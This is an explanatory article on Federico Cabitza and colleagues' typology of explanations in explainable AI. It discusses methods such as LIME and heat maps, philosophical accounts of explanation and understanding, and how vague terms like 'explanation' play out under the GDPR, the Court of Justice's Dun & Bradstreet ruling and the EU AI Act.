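# Federico Cabitza's typology of explanation in explainable AI

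## What problem was the typology meant to solve?

Explainable AI (XAI) research tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Researchers in the field have developed many methods, but they disagree about what the word "explanation" covers. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) tried to clarify this in *Quod erat demonstrandum?*, which proposes a typology that sorts explanations of AI systems into kinds, along with criteria for judging how good an explanation is.

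### Black boxes and the demand for reasons

Expert systems, the older kind of medical AI, run on explicit rules that specialists wrote. A doctor who doubts the advice can, in principle, read the rules. Most newer systems derive their rules from large quantities of data, and they may have an enormous number of rules that no person wrote. People call these systems black boxes because they cannot follow how the systems get from input to output. *Painting the Black Box White* (2023), a paper in which Cabitza's group tested AI support on cardiologists, traces the debate about explanation to this shift from handwritten rules to rules derived from data.

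Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) pointed out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that users of a black-box model have to decide whether to act on a single prediction and whether to use the model at all, and that a good test score is an unreliable basis for either decision. One of their classifiers sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% right on posts held back from training. When they looked at which words drove a prediction, they found "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The accuracy depended on a quirk of the collection that nobody would have seen from the score. They also cited a case in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with what a model was supposed to predict.

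### What an XAI method delivers

Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, researchers mostly rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for an existing model that wasn't built to be readable.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate their own post-hoc method, LIME, with a patient for whom a model predicts flu. The doctor gets a short list of input features (the separate pieces of information that go into the model, here symptoms) with a weight on each. Sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. To find the weights, LIME makes many altered copies of the patient's record with some features removed, and runs each copy through the black box. It then fits a simple model to the answers, giving more influence to the copies that most resemble the real patient. If *f* is the black box and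 *g* a candidate simple model, LIME searches for the *g* that minimises

L(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

Here L measures how badly *g* mimics *f* on cases close to the patient, π sets what counts as close, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is, for example how many features have a nonzero weight. A longer list of features will often mimic the black box better but be harder to read, so somebody has to decide what makes an explanation good before the method can run.

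For images, explanation methods usually produce a heat map. Software colours the areas of an X-ray that most influenced the output, so that a doctor can check whether they are medically relevant. *PulmoX-Net*, which describes a 2026 classifier for chest X-rays, uses a common technique called Grad-CAM. It works backwards from the score for the predicted class to measure how strongly that score responds to activity in the network's last convolutional layer, which still keeps a rough layout of the image. Clinicians reviewed 100 of these maps, all for images that the model had classified correctly, and gave them an average plausibility of 4.39 out of 5. This rating measures only how well the maps matched the clinicians' expectations.

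Other evidence is less favorable to heat maps. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that, in a test, seven heat-map methods were consistently worse than radiologists at locating signs of ten conditions commonly diagnosed from X-rays. Even a well-placed highlight is ambiguous, according to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*. If a map highlights a kidney, nobody knows whether the output depended on the kidney or on something else in the same spot. They think this is less of a problem for a list of features from a health record, because a glucose value, unlike a pixel, means something by itself.

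### Explanandum and explanans

Philosophers had terms for the parts of an explanation long before anyone wanted to explain a neural network. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) called the sentence describing what needs explaining the *explanandum*, and the sentences offered to account for it the *explanans* (plural *explanantia*). If someone asks why there is smoke and is told that there is a fire, "there is smoke" is the explanandum and "there is a fire" is the explanans.

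Hempel and Oppenheim would not have accepted the answer "There is a fire" as complete without at least a law about burning things giving off smoke. Their own example was a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water: the column drops for a moment and then climbs. They explained this by combining particular facts (a glass tube, mercury inside it, hot water around it) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and conduct heat. The glass warms first and expands, which makes room for the mercury to sink. Then the mercury warms and expands more than the glass. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the explanandum follow logically from the explanans, and that the explanans include a general law needed for the deduction, be testable by observation or experiment, and be true.

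Hardly any XAI output would pass. A heat map, for example, contains no law and isn't a sentence. XAI researchers have mostly taken from the 1948 paper its division of an explanation into parts, which is still useful because it makes them say what the explanandum is. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, attribute much of the confusion in XAI to researchers who leave this open. For the flu patient, the explanandum might be that the model's output was "flu", or that the patient has flu. LIME's weights concern the model's output, and they can be accurate about that even if the patient has a cold. Cabitza and colleagues based their typology on the explanandum.

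### The seven authors

Cabitza is an associate professor at the University of Milano-Bicocca. According to his university profile, *Cabitza Federico Antonio Niccolo' Amedeo*, he is a computer engineer who teaches human-computer interaction and has worked closely with several hospitals since 2016. He studies what happens when doctors use AI advice, particularly automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. This background makes the person who receives an explanation as much a part of the typology's subject as the software that generates it.

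Andrea Campagner and Chiara Natali work with Cabitza at Milano-Bicocca, and Andreas Holzinger is a computer scientist with posts in Graz and Vienna. The remaining three, Gianclaudio Malgieri, David Schneeberger and Karl Stöger, are legal scholars. The meaning of "explanation" matters to lawyers because legislators use the word and related terms without defining them. *The Tower of Babel in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Schneeberger, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) returned to this problem the following year, with Cabitza, Campagner and Holzinger among the co-authors.

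The typology appeared online on 24 September 2022 and in volume 213 of *Expert Systems with Applications*, dated 1 March 2023. The full text is closed in the university's repository, so this account relies on the public abstract and on papers that restate the framework.

### One word, many meanings

In *Painting the Black Box White*, published in the same month as the journal volume, the group restates the complaint behind the typology. They write that the "disarming heterogeneity" in definitions of explanation makes the debate hard to follow or join, and that researchers also attribute various characteristics to "good" explanations. *An Objective Metric for Explainable AI* (2021) counts at least five definitions in philosophy alone, one for each theory of explanation it considers, with no complete agreement between them. According to the *XAI Handbook* (2021), most definitions within XAI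 treat "explanation" and "interpretation" similarly, and some treat them as synonyms.

Suppose a hospital is choosing a tool that reads chest X-rays, and its engineer and its radiologist both call the tool explainable. The engineer means that the heat map is faithful to the software, so covering the red area lowers the tool's score. The radiologist means that the tool prints a reason a colleague would accept, such as the visible edge of a collapsed lung. Either could be right while the other is wrong, because a sound medical reason may have no connection with the computation that produced the output, and a faithful map may highlight a label in the corner of the film. If a salesperson offers the hospital a "more explainable" tool, they won't agree on what evidence to ask for.

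Two engineers can get stuck as well. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness*, show this with a tiny prediction problem. Let Y be the thing to predict, let X₂ be a disturbance that has nothing to do with Y, and let X₁ be a measurement that mixes the two:

X₁ = Y − X₂

Adding the inputs together recovers Y exactly, so the best linear model gives X₁ and X₂ equal weight. X₂ by itself carries no information about Y, and a doctor who saw it near the top of a list of reasons would draw the wrong conclusion. But removing it makes the predictions worse, so a common test of whether an explanation is faithful counts it as important. Haufe and colleagues give a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so the model uses the patient's age to correct the reading.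 LIME and several other popular methods give weight to such features.

It is hard to call that a bug in LIME, because nobody had specified what the correct list would be. This is the main criticism Haufe and colleagues make. The algorithm itself defines importance, so there is nothing independent to check it against. They wrote two years after the typology first appeared, and the problem they identify is close to the one Cabitza saw. Their solution is more mathematical than sorting explanations into kinds, since they want researchers to state formal problems before designing methods.

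Variety is less obviously a fault. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, accepts that there are many types of explanation with different standards, and charts which XAI methods suit which type. Freiesleben and König give a good example of why one standard isn't enough. An explanation that mentions age is no use to someone who wants to know how to get a better decision next time, since nobody can become younger, but someone who suspects discrimination may need it to contest the decision. So a single definition of the best explanation would probably do harm. The damage comes from using the word "explanation" for all of these things without saying which is meant, and a typology looks like a better remedy for that than another definition.

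### Miller's earlier charge

Miller had criticized the foundations of XAI before Cabitza's group did. His *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018) surveyed more than 250 publications on explanation from social science venues and concluded that most XAI research relied on the researchers' own intuitions about what makes a good explanation. He described this with a borrowed phrase, "the inmates running the asylum", because the experts who best understand a model are badly placed to judge what will help a lay user.

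Miller's literature review found that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. If a program labels a picture "spider" and the user expected "beetle", a useful answer is that the animal has eight legs and a beetle has six. The answer can leave out nearly everything else about the program. People also expect one or two causes selected from many, and they find causes more satisfying than statistics. When they explain something, they adapt the explanation to what they think the listener already believes. LIME's list for the flu patient selects a few symptoms, but nobody asked the doctor which other illness was being considered.

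Miller's remedy was to build XAI on this research. He treated an explanation as an answer to a why-question, concentrated on causes, and excluded non-causal explanations, such as an account of what a remark meant, from his survey. This was a reasonable way to keep an already huge survey manageable. It gave XAI a well-grounded account of one sort of explanation but left open how other things called explanations relate to it.

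More user studies alone would not have closed that gap. Freiesleben and König argue that such studies can show which explanations are good for a particular person, but that deciding what counts as an explanation takes conceptual work. Cabitza and colleagues wanted both the studies and the conceptual work, and in their abstract they ask XAI scholars for "clear inventories, clear verification criteria, and clear validation methods". The inventory has to come early because the engineer and the radiologist can't test a claim that a tool is explainable until they have decided which kind of explanation it should give.

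## What counts as an explanation, and what kinds are there?

Cabitza's group defines an explanation broadly, as any output of an XAI system that describes, enriches or complements another, main output. The group calls the explanatory output a meta-output. The definition comes from the typology, and *Painting the Black Box White* adopts it as a simplification.

In that paper's experiment, cardiologists read ECGs, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For one patient, the screen showed the advice "atrial fibrillation", with the text "absence of P waves and irregularities in the frequency of the QRS complexes" below it. A P wave is the small bump recorded when the heart's upper chambers activate, and a QRS complex is the tall spike that follows when the lower chambers do. In atrial fibrillation, the upper chambers quiver instead of contracting together, so the bumps disappear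 and the spikes come at uneven intervals. The diagnosis is the main output, and the text about P waves is the meta-output.

### The parts of an explanation

In their abstract, Cabitza and colleagues say an explanation has three parts: an explanandum, one or more explanantia, and a relationship between them. The ECG text contains two explanantia, the missing P waves and the uneven QRS complexes. The explanandum concerns atrial fibrillation, but it isn't obvious exactly what it is. The screen doesn't show the doctor how the explanantia relate to it.

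Hempel and Oppenheim would have required the explanandum to follow logically from the explanantia. Philosophers have since proposed other relationships, and *How can we trust opaque systems?* (2025) reviews several of them. In a statistical-relevance explanation, the explanantia make the explanandum more or less probable, whether or not they cause it. In a causal-mechanistic explanation, they are part of the mechanism that brings it about. The missing P waves are a good statistical-relevance explanation of atrial fibrillation, because it is much more likely in a patient whose recording lacks them, but a poor causal-mechanistic one, because the fibrillation causes their absence. Freiesleben and König think that people usually want the causal kind, but concede that it is harder to establish than an association.

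Cabitza and colleagues chose to sort explanations by explanandum, but they mention two other bases: how a system presents the explanantia, and how the explanantia relate to the explanandum. Presentation is the easiest to see. A buyer could tell at a glance whether an ECG tool prints its explanantia as a sentence or colours the relevant stretches of the recording. But two identical sentences may have different explananda, and then a doctor needs different evidence to check them. Sorting by explanandum seems the right choice for the confusion that the group wanted to clear up.

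The abstract doesn't list the resulting types. In *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods*, Speith describes a trend of competing taxonomies of XAI methods. Schneeberger and colleagues group the 2023 typology instead with work on the notion of explanation itself, and regard all such surveys as only a starting point for agreeing on definitions.

### What does the ECG text explain?

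The ECG text has at least three possible explananda: the model's computation, the patient's condition, and why a doctor should agree with the advice. (This is an application of the framework. The abstract works through no examples.)

The experiment involved no computation to explain, because the researchers simulated the AI. A cardiologist wrote the texts, although the participants believed software had generated them. If a real neural network had given the same advice, the text would amount to a claim that the network's output was "atrial fibrillation" because the P waves were missing. An engineer could test this claim by drawing P waves into the recording and running the network again. If the output stayed the same, the claim would probably be false, and the network might have relied on the uneven rhythm alone.

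A patient who asks why they have atrial fibrillation may want to hear about causes such as high blood pressure or a damaged heart valve. Missing P waves are a sign of the condition, so they help show that the patient has it but don't explain why.

The text explains the third explanandum best. A doctor who sees the advice can look for P waves on the recording, find none, and have a good reason to accept the diagnosis. The absence of P waves would support the diagnosis even if the network's output were random.

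A doctor who takes the text as a description of the network's computation will believe that the network checks for P waves, and may therefore trust a wrong label for a later patient. Some people have an uneven rhythm with visible P waves, for example because of extra beats. The doctor will expect the network to classify these patients correctly, but if it responds only to the uneven rhythm, it will label them as having atrial fibrillation.

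### Explanation and justification

Read in this third way, the text is a justification. It gives reasons for accepting an output rather than describing how the output came about. *Modelling GDPR-Compliant Explanations for Trustworthy AI* (2021) makes a similar distinction between causal explanations and justificatory ones, which concern why a decision is good. It treats appeals to permissions, obligations and prohibitions as a special case of justification. An example would be "The guidelines forbid this drug for children."

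The distinction predates today's black-box models. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), many early expert systems just put their rules into words. Developers found this inadequate and began to add justifications, which researchers argued made people more willing to adopt the systems. The same review warns that justifications can end up being used to persuade. The ECG text carries this risk, because a fluent sentence about P waves could make a wrong diagnosis more convincing.

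People often report how they reached a conclusion and give a reason to accept it in the same statement. A cardiologist who says "I diagnosed atrial fibrillation because there were no P waves" is normally doing both. Graff argues in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* that XAI output does not give a model's reasons in this double sense, though some philosophers have defended the view that it does. The two main families of theories about explaining something by reasons are built on causes and dispositions, and on interpretation, and Graff thinks that neither applies to XAI. If Graff is right, a hospital would have to check the medical reason and the account of the computation separately.

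Justifications and causal explanations are easy to confuse when software writes them in ordinary language. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2019) observes that such texts come closer than any other method to everyday causal explanations but needn't be true, however plausible they look. Páez cites Ehsan and colleagues, who call their own generated texts rationalisations and compare them to the reasons people make up on the spot when they don't fully know why they did something. A rationalisation that cites missing P waves could still be a sound justification if the P waves really are missing. But in *Explainable AI in healthcare*, Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025) point out that many people in healthcare need causal explanations, which XAI methods often can't provide, and a doctor who gets a fluent justification instead may not notice the difference.

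### Is the definition too broad?

Under the group's definition, a meta-output can be an explanation even if it is false or improves nobody's understanding. For example, the text "This is atrial fibrillation because the rhythm is that of atrial fibrillation" would qualify. Before the typology appeared, Páez had already complained that XAI researchers use "explanation" for whatever makes a model or its decisions better understood, which "threatens to trivialize the term". The group's definition is even looser because it doesn't require better understanding.

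The definition does exclude some things, such as a notice about a software update, which isn't a meta-output because it has nothing to do with the diagnosis. In *How to Explain in XAI?*, a doctoral project at Cabitza's university, Fregosi (2025) adds a purpose to the definition, requiring the system to aim to make AI advice easier for its intended users to understand, make their own and use. Fregosi accepts that the result needn't be an explanation in the everyday sense. But a purpose is easy to claim, so the circular text about atrial fibrillation could still qualify.

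The best argument for the broad definition is that it allows explanations to be wrong. *Painting the Black Box White* stresses that explanations, like any AI output, can be correct or incorrect. If the definition required explanations to be true, an ECG tool that reported P waves as missing when they were clearly visible on the recording would have given no explanation, rather than a bad one. A researcher measuring how often the tool's explanations were wrong would get zero by definition.

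A definition based on success has a similar problem. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* proposes that material is an explanation only if it has explanatory value for particular individuals, which depends on their knowledge, goals and situation. The ECG text may therefore be an explanation for a cardiologist but not for a patient who has never heard of P waves. This sensibly describes what it takes to explain something to somebody, but a hospital could not record whether its software had supplied an explanation until it had asked every reader.

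The definition used by Cabitza's group is not the only one that leaves room for error. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* uses the term "candidate explanation" for material that someone offers as an explanation, which may fail to be one. A researcher with a strict definition could count failed candidates and get the same number that Cabitza's group would report as wrong explanations. The two sides disagree largely about whether to use the word "explanation" for everything offered as one or only for what succeeds.

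The choice of definition still matters outside research. Under the broad definition, a manufacturer who advertises "explanations" promises only a second output. Researchers who adopt this definition then test the quality of that output, but buyers may assume that someone has already tested it. The criteria for quality are therefore very important.

### Judging an explanation

Cabitza and colleagues distinguish two complementary perspectives on the quality of an explanation, epistemological and psychological (or cognitive). Epistemological criteria presumably concern whether the explanation is true and supports what it is meant to support, while psychological ones concern what it does for the person who receives it. If P waves are visible on the recording, the ECG text is false, even if a cardiologist finds it clear. A complete printout of the network's internal values would be accurate but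 useless to any doctor.

Yao also holds that truth and understanding need separate tests. In Yao's example, teachers start with Newton's physics, which is not strictly true, because students understand it better than relativity and quantum mechanics.

*Painting the Black Box White* adds the practical standard that good explanations make the XAI system more usable. The group breaks this down into whether people make fewer errors, decide more easily or quickly, and are more satisfied with the advice. These criteria can also conflict. A false but reassuring text may save a doctor time and leave her more satisfied with a wrong diagnosis.

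The ECG tool illustrates the group's request for inventories, verification criteria and validation methods. Engineers usually use "verification" to mean checking a product against its specification and "validation" to mean checking that it does what its users need. An inventory would record that the tool's text is meant to justify the diagnosis. To verify the text, a cardiologist might compare a sample of texts with the recordings. Validation would require finding out whether doctors diagnose better with the texts than without them. If the inventory instead listed the text as an account of the computation, the cardiologist's comparison would be the wrong check, and an engineer would have to run altered recordings through the network.

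### Yao's four types

Yao uses two axes to sort explanations into four types, according to how people should evaluate them. One axis runs from the mechanisms inside a model to its social setting, and the other from particular outputs to general behaviour.

| Type | Position | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic | Mechanistic, particular | Find what in the model produced an output | Heat maps, LIME |
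| Explication | Social, particular | Make an output understandable to a person | Interface design, "what-if" tools |
| Expectation | Mechanistic, general | Know how the model tends to behave | Readable models, robustness work |
| Role | Social, general | Justify using the model in its setting | Human review, regulation |

The scheme rests on a theory of causation in which X causes Y if manipulating X changes Y or its probability. Each type of explanation points to something different that a person could change. An engineer who wants a different output has to work on the trained model, while one who wants a general guarantee has to choose a suitable model design. If doctors can't follow the output, its presentation has to change. A hospital that doubts whether the tool should be used in its current role can change the procedures around it, for example by having a person review each case.

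No type of explanation can replace another. Yao illustrates this with a patient who has received the wrong prescription. Knowing that the prescriber was a qualified doctor doesn't explain what went wrong, because the doctor may have made a mistake or used a faulty instrument. But the qualification does matter if the question is whether this person was allowed to prescribe at all.

The types do depend on one another. Yao wants every explication to rest on an accurate diagnostic explanation, so that what people understand matches what the model did. As a justification, the ECG text needs only the recording, and a doctor can use it without knowing anything about the network. Under Yao's rule, it would also have to match the network's computation. The text doesn't fit easily under Yao's role explanations either, because these justify using a model, not accepting one diagnosis. Yao says the taxonomy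 is incomplete, and reasons for accepting a single output seem to be one of the gaps.

Cabitza's group calls every meta-output an explanation, whereas Yao would prefer to call tools such as heat maps "AI model diagnostics", so that people don't give them too much authority. Yao compares these tools to a plane's flight recorder. Investigators start with its data, but they also look at the pilots, the maintenance crews and the rules they worked under before explaining the crash.

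### Understanding in place of explanation

Páez doubts that XAI should aim at explanations at all. In the philosophical tradition that Páez draws on, an explanation has to be true. A true explanation of one decision by a black box would require access to the causes inside it, and Páez argues that this access is unavailable for opaque models. Understanding doesn't require everything to be accurate. A subway map shows the wrong distances between stations and the wrong positions for the tunnels, but it helps passengers understand the network as long as the lines, stations and intersections are correct.

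By analogy, a simple model that imitates a black box can give people real understanding without being completely faithful to it. Páez requires that the simple model fit the black box well enough, come with information about where it fails, and be understandable to its users.

Páez also requires a user to do more than repeat a cause. Someone who has heard on television that greenhouse gases warm the planet knows why it is warming. But they don't understand why if they have no idea what would happen to temperatures without human activity. Similarly, a cardiologist who has read the ECG text can't work out from it what the software would advise for an uneven rhythm with P waves.

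She could try a few such recordings and watch the output, but this would show her only how outputs vary with inputs. Páez considers such knowledge too weak and puts LIME in this category. Relying on this knowledge amounts to trusting an oracle, and patterns that held in past data may fail in new data.

The weakest point in this argument is its claim that a true explanation is impossible in principle. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) mention an attempt by Cammarata and colleagues to understand a deep neural network so thoroughly that a person could rebuild it by setting the connections by hand. The attempt doesn't prove that this is feasible for a large medical model, but it makes "in principle" look too strong. The case for studying understanding can be made without that claim, because even a true explanation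 may be useless to the person who gets it.

"Understanding" is hardly clearer than "explanation", though, and Speith and colleagues try to make it measurable by describing it as a set of abilities. They illustrate these with software that ranks job applicants, one of whom they call April:

- *Recognizing* is knowing what an output means, for example that April ranks tenth.
- *Assessing* is judging correctly when an output, or some other aspect of the system, is inadequate.
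- *Predicting* is anticipating the output, as when a consultant expects April to rank well at a certain company.
- *Intervening* is changing something to reach a goal. April might add a detail to her application that is known to count, and a developer might alter the software.
- *Explaining* is describing causes, or how the parts of the system work together.
- *Designing* is being able to specify the whole system.

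Researchers have tested most of these. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between classifiers, which tests assessing. Piltaver and colleagues asked participants to work out what a decision tree would output for a given input and which values they would need to change to get a different result. Speith and colleagues know of no empirical test of designing, which is usually too difficult for a study.

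The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but Speith and colleagues don't think everyone needs them. If the software rejects April, she needs to assess whether the decision was unfair to her. An auditor who has to vouch for the system as a whole must also be able to predict that it will stay fair, and a developer who has to repair an unfair system must be able to intervene.

This list brings the two kinds of quality criteria closer together. Assessing means judging *correctly*, so a persuasive but false text about P waves fails if it leads a cardiologist to accept a wrong diagnosis, even if she feels she understands the case perfectly. A true text should help her assess that diagnosis, but it won't help her much to predict the next one. An engineer may have the opposite problem. Speith and colleagues note that a person without knowledge of the subject can be able to explain an output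 but not to judge whether it was appropriate.

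## Why do vague terms matter for law and technical standards?

Researchers who disagree about what "explanation" means can each define it in their papers, but a company legally required to give a customer an explanation can't choose its own definition. It may learn only in court that it used the wrong one. Schneeberger and colleagues reviewed ethics guidelines, European laws and technical standards, and found no common vocabulary in any of them.

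### Guidelines and laws

Lawmakers often draw on ethics guidelines, so vague wording there can end up in legislation. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has a single principle of transparency and explainability that covers both making people aware that they are dealing with an AI system and giving them information on "the factors, and the logic" behind an outcome so that they can challenge it. A notice on a website would be enough for the first, while the second may require an XAI method.

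An expert group appointed by the European Commission was more careful, splitting transparency into traceability (documenting the data and algorithms), explainability, and communication (telling people that they are dealing with AI and what its limits are). But its definition of explainability covers both the technical process and the human decisions around it, such as why an organisation uses the system, and the group didn't specify what developers should build.

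Some laws are clearer than the law on automated decisions, and a developer could tell from their wording which duties may require an XAI method. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, companies must report every year on their automated content moderation, including its error rates. They must also tell people the main parameters that led to them seeing a particular advert and, where applicable, how to change them. Schneeberger and colleagues think that the duty to explain adverts may require an XAI method and that the reporting duty doesn't seem to.

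### "The logic involved"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that software makes about people without substantial human involvement. Where it permits such a decision, the person has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Some lawyers take this to mean an account of that one decision, which XAI researchers call a local explanation. Others take it to mean an account of how the system works in general, which researchers call a global explanation.

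Suppose a lender's model lowers the score of people who have recently moved house, but only if they are under 25. Recent moves hardly matter across all applicants, so a global list of important features would rank them near the bottom. But for a 23-year-old who moved last month, the move may have determined her score. She would learn this from a local explanation but be misled by the global one.

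The lender's engineers would have different work to do as well. For a global explanation, they can measure once how much each feature matters on average, and send everybody the same page until they retrain the model. For a local one, they have to keep each applicant's data and the version of the model that scored it, and run a method such as LIME again for every person who asks. They could also offer a counterfactual explanation, which tells the applicant what would have changed the result. If *f*(*x*) is the score for her data *x*, and *t* is the pass mark, they look for the smallest change δ for which

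*f*(*x* + δ) ≥ *t*

Somebody has to decide what "smallest" means here, because there is no natural way to compare a year of age with a change of address.

In March 2023 Advocate General Pikamäe, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice, gave an opinion on the phrase. He thought companies should provide general information on the factors and their weighting "at an aggregated level", which sounds like a global explanation, but also the reasons for "a certain result", which sounds like a local one. Schneeberger and colleagues noticed the contradiction and guessed that the global reading would prevail.

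Austrian institutions also disagreed about what companies should explain, according to *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report Schneeberger co-wrote for an Austrian ministry. In 2020 the country's data protection authority wanted companies to explain why a person had received a particular rating, or to give equally informative details. In 2024 the Federal Administrative Court asked only for the principle behind the calculation.

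### What the Court of Justice decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) arose from a dispute over a phone contract. A mobile operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as too great a risk. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court held in 2019 that this information was insufficient, but the authorities then couldn't agree on what else the agency had to tell her, and the Court of Justice ruled only after more than five years.

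An expert appointed by a Vienna court had wanted the agency to give CK the mathematical formula and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The agency would also have had to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check the formula and values.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK could demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But the Vienna court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency claimed that some of the information was a trade secret, it would have to show that information to the authority or court, which would decide how much CK could see.

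The judges arrived at "procedure and principles" partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English version has "logic", the Czech has a word for "procedure" and the Polish has one for "principles". Where the English has "meaningful", the Dutch has a word for "useful" and the Romanian has one for "relevant". The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the vague wording gave CK a broader right than any single translation would have.

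The ruling requires both kinds of quality that Cabitza's group distinguishes. The agency has to describe what it actually did, so a plausible justification unconnected with the calculation is not enough, and CK has to be able to understand the description. A counterfactual is easy to understand, but it includes only the data that would have changed the result. That may not be enough, because the Court also held that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used.

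Hospes and colleagues also think that counterfactuals will sometimes be insufficient. They think the Court put more weight on the individual decision but did not settle the choice between local and global explanations. Schneeberger and colleagues had predicted roughly the opposite, which was reasonable given the evidence in 2023.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when Schneeberger and colleagues wrote. Article 13 required high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent" for users to "interpret" the output, but the draft defined neither term. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, proposed replacing "interpret" with "understand", which Schneeberger and colleagues call equally vague. The European Parliament proposed that providers use all technical means available under the state of the art. That requirement could have made XAI methods compulsory as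 they matured, but the Parliament also wrote that users need only "generally" know how the system works.

The final text, on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, keeps both of the original terms and leaves out the Parliament's test. It gives the right to "deployers", the organisations that use a system, such as hospitals. They must receive instructions covering the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may affect that accuracy and, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A manufacturer whose tool provides no explanations could plausibly leave out the information on explaining output. It is therefore about as unclear as it was in 2023 whether Article 13 ever requires an XAI method.

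The Parliament added a separate right for people affected by a decision. Under *Article 86* (European Commission), they can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The explanandum here is the deployer's decision, based on the system's output. If a bank employee sees a low credit score, looks at the applicant's payslips and refuses the loan, LIME can list what lowered the score, but the bank has to explain how the payslips affected the decision.

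Lawyers already disagree about what the "main elements" are. The Parliament's draft listed the "main parameters" and the "related input data". The final text mentions neither, but Hospes and colleagues argue that people need to know the input data to exercise their rights. They also think that the bank must explain which features weighed most, because this can reveal discrimination. Hacker, another legal scholar, whom they cite, doubts that the right generally extends so far. BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation, wants explanations that enable people to challenge decisions effectively, which would favour the wider reading.

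Article 86 has a gap for medicine. The Act has two groups of high-risk systems: certain products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as medical devices, and uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring. The Parliament's draft would have covered both groups, and Schneeberger and colleagues illustrated that draft with a doctor's diagnosis. The final article covers only Annex III. Software that reads ECGs would normally count as a medical device, so a patient misdiagnosed with its help would probably have no claim under Article 86. The GDPR right wouldn't usually help either, because the doctor makes the decision.

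The Act's dates also make it unclear whether the right to an explanation applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for the product group. It did not postpone Article 86, which contains the right to an explanation. Article 86 falls under the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026, which remains in the amended text that the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces as *Article 113*. By its wording, the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. The amendment strengthens this argument because it largely exempts systems already on the market by that date unless their design changes significantly.

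### Who writes the definitions?

Legislators keep their wording abstract partly because they can't amend a law every time the technology changes. They leave the technical detail to standards bodies. For the AI Act, the Commission asks three European organisations to write or adapt standards, and a company that follows the resulting "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. Most companies would rather follow a standard than interpret "sufficiently transparent" themselves, so the standard's definition will matter more in practice than any journal definition.

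In 2023 a joint committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC was drafting standards on transparency and explainability. One definition under discussion described an algorithm's explainability as a system's capability to "correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". An ECG tool that prints a sound medical reason for its diagnosis would fail this definition if the reason had nothing to do with the computation. Cabitza's group would still call that text an explanation. If the ISO wording became the harmonised definition, a manufacturer might remove the text even though it is useful, or be tempted to present it as an account of how the software reached its diagnosis.

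The IEEE, an engineers' association, had already published a standard that sets out increasingly demanding levels of transparency but doesn't specify which XAI methods would reach them. Germany's standards bodies saw a need for testable requirements and for more basic research on the methods.

Schneeberger and colleagues worry about who takes part in setting standards. Standards bodies are often private, and the public has little control over them. Large companies can lobby for definitions that suit their products. Small developers may have to pay even to read the standards, because bodies such as ISO keep the copyright. They also report very low participation by academics, but give no figures. The Parliament had noticed the problem too, and had proposed a duty to ensure balanced representation.

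By 2026 the more immediate problem was that the standards were late, which the European Union gave as one of its reasons for postponing the high-risk rules. The delay gives researchers more time to influence the definitions, if they have useful proposals to make.

### Can scholars vote on a definition?

Schneeberger and colleagues propose that researchers agree on a vocabulary in four steps:

1. Collect the main definitions from the most influential articles and the most comprehensive reviews.
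2. Ask the authors of those works, and people registered at major XAI conferences, to rate each definition for precision, clarity and comprehensiveness.
3. Aggregate the ratings.
4. Return the results to the participants, and repeat the process a few times if necessary to bring their answers closer together.

This resembles the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire in several rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. The paper suggests starting at CD-MAKE, the conference where it appeared. The terms put to a vote would include "explanation", "explainability" and "transparency".

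A vote works well for choosing labels. Whether people call an account of one decision "local" or "individual" matters little, as long as they all use the same word. Legislators could then write that word into law. The GDPR might have caused less trouble if its drafters had been able to use such a word.

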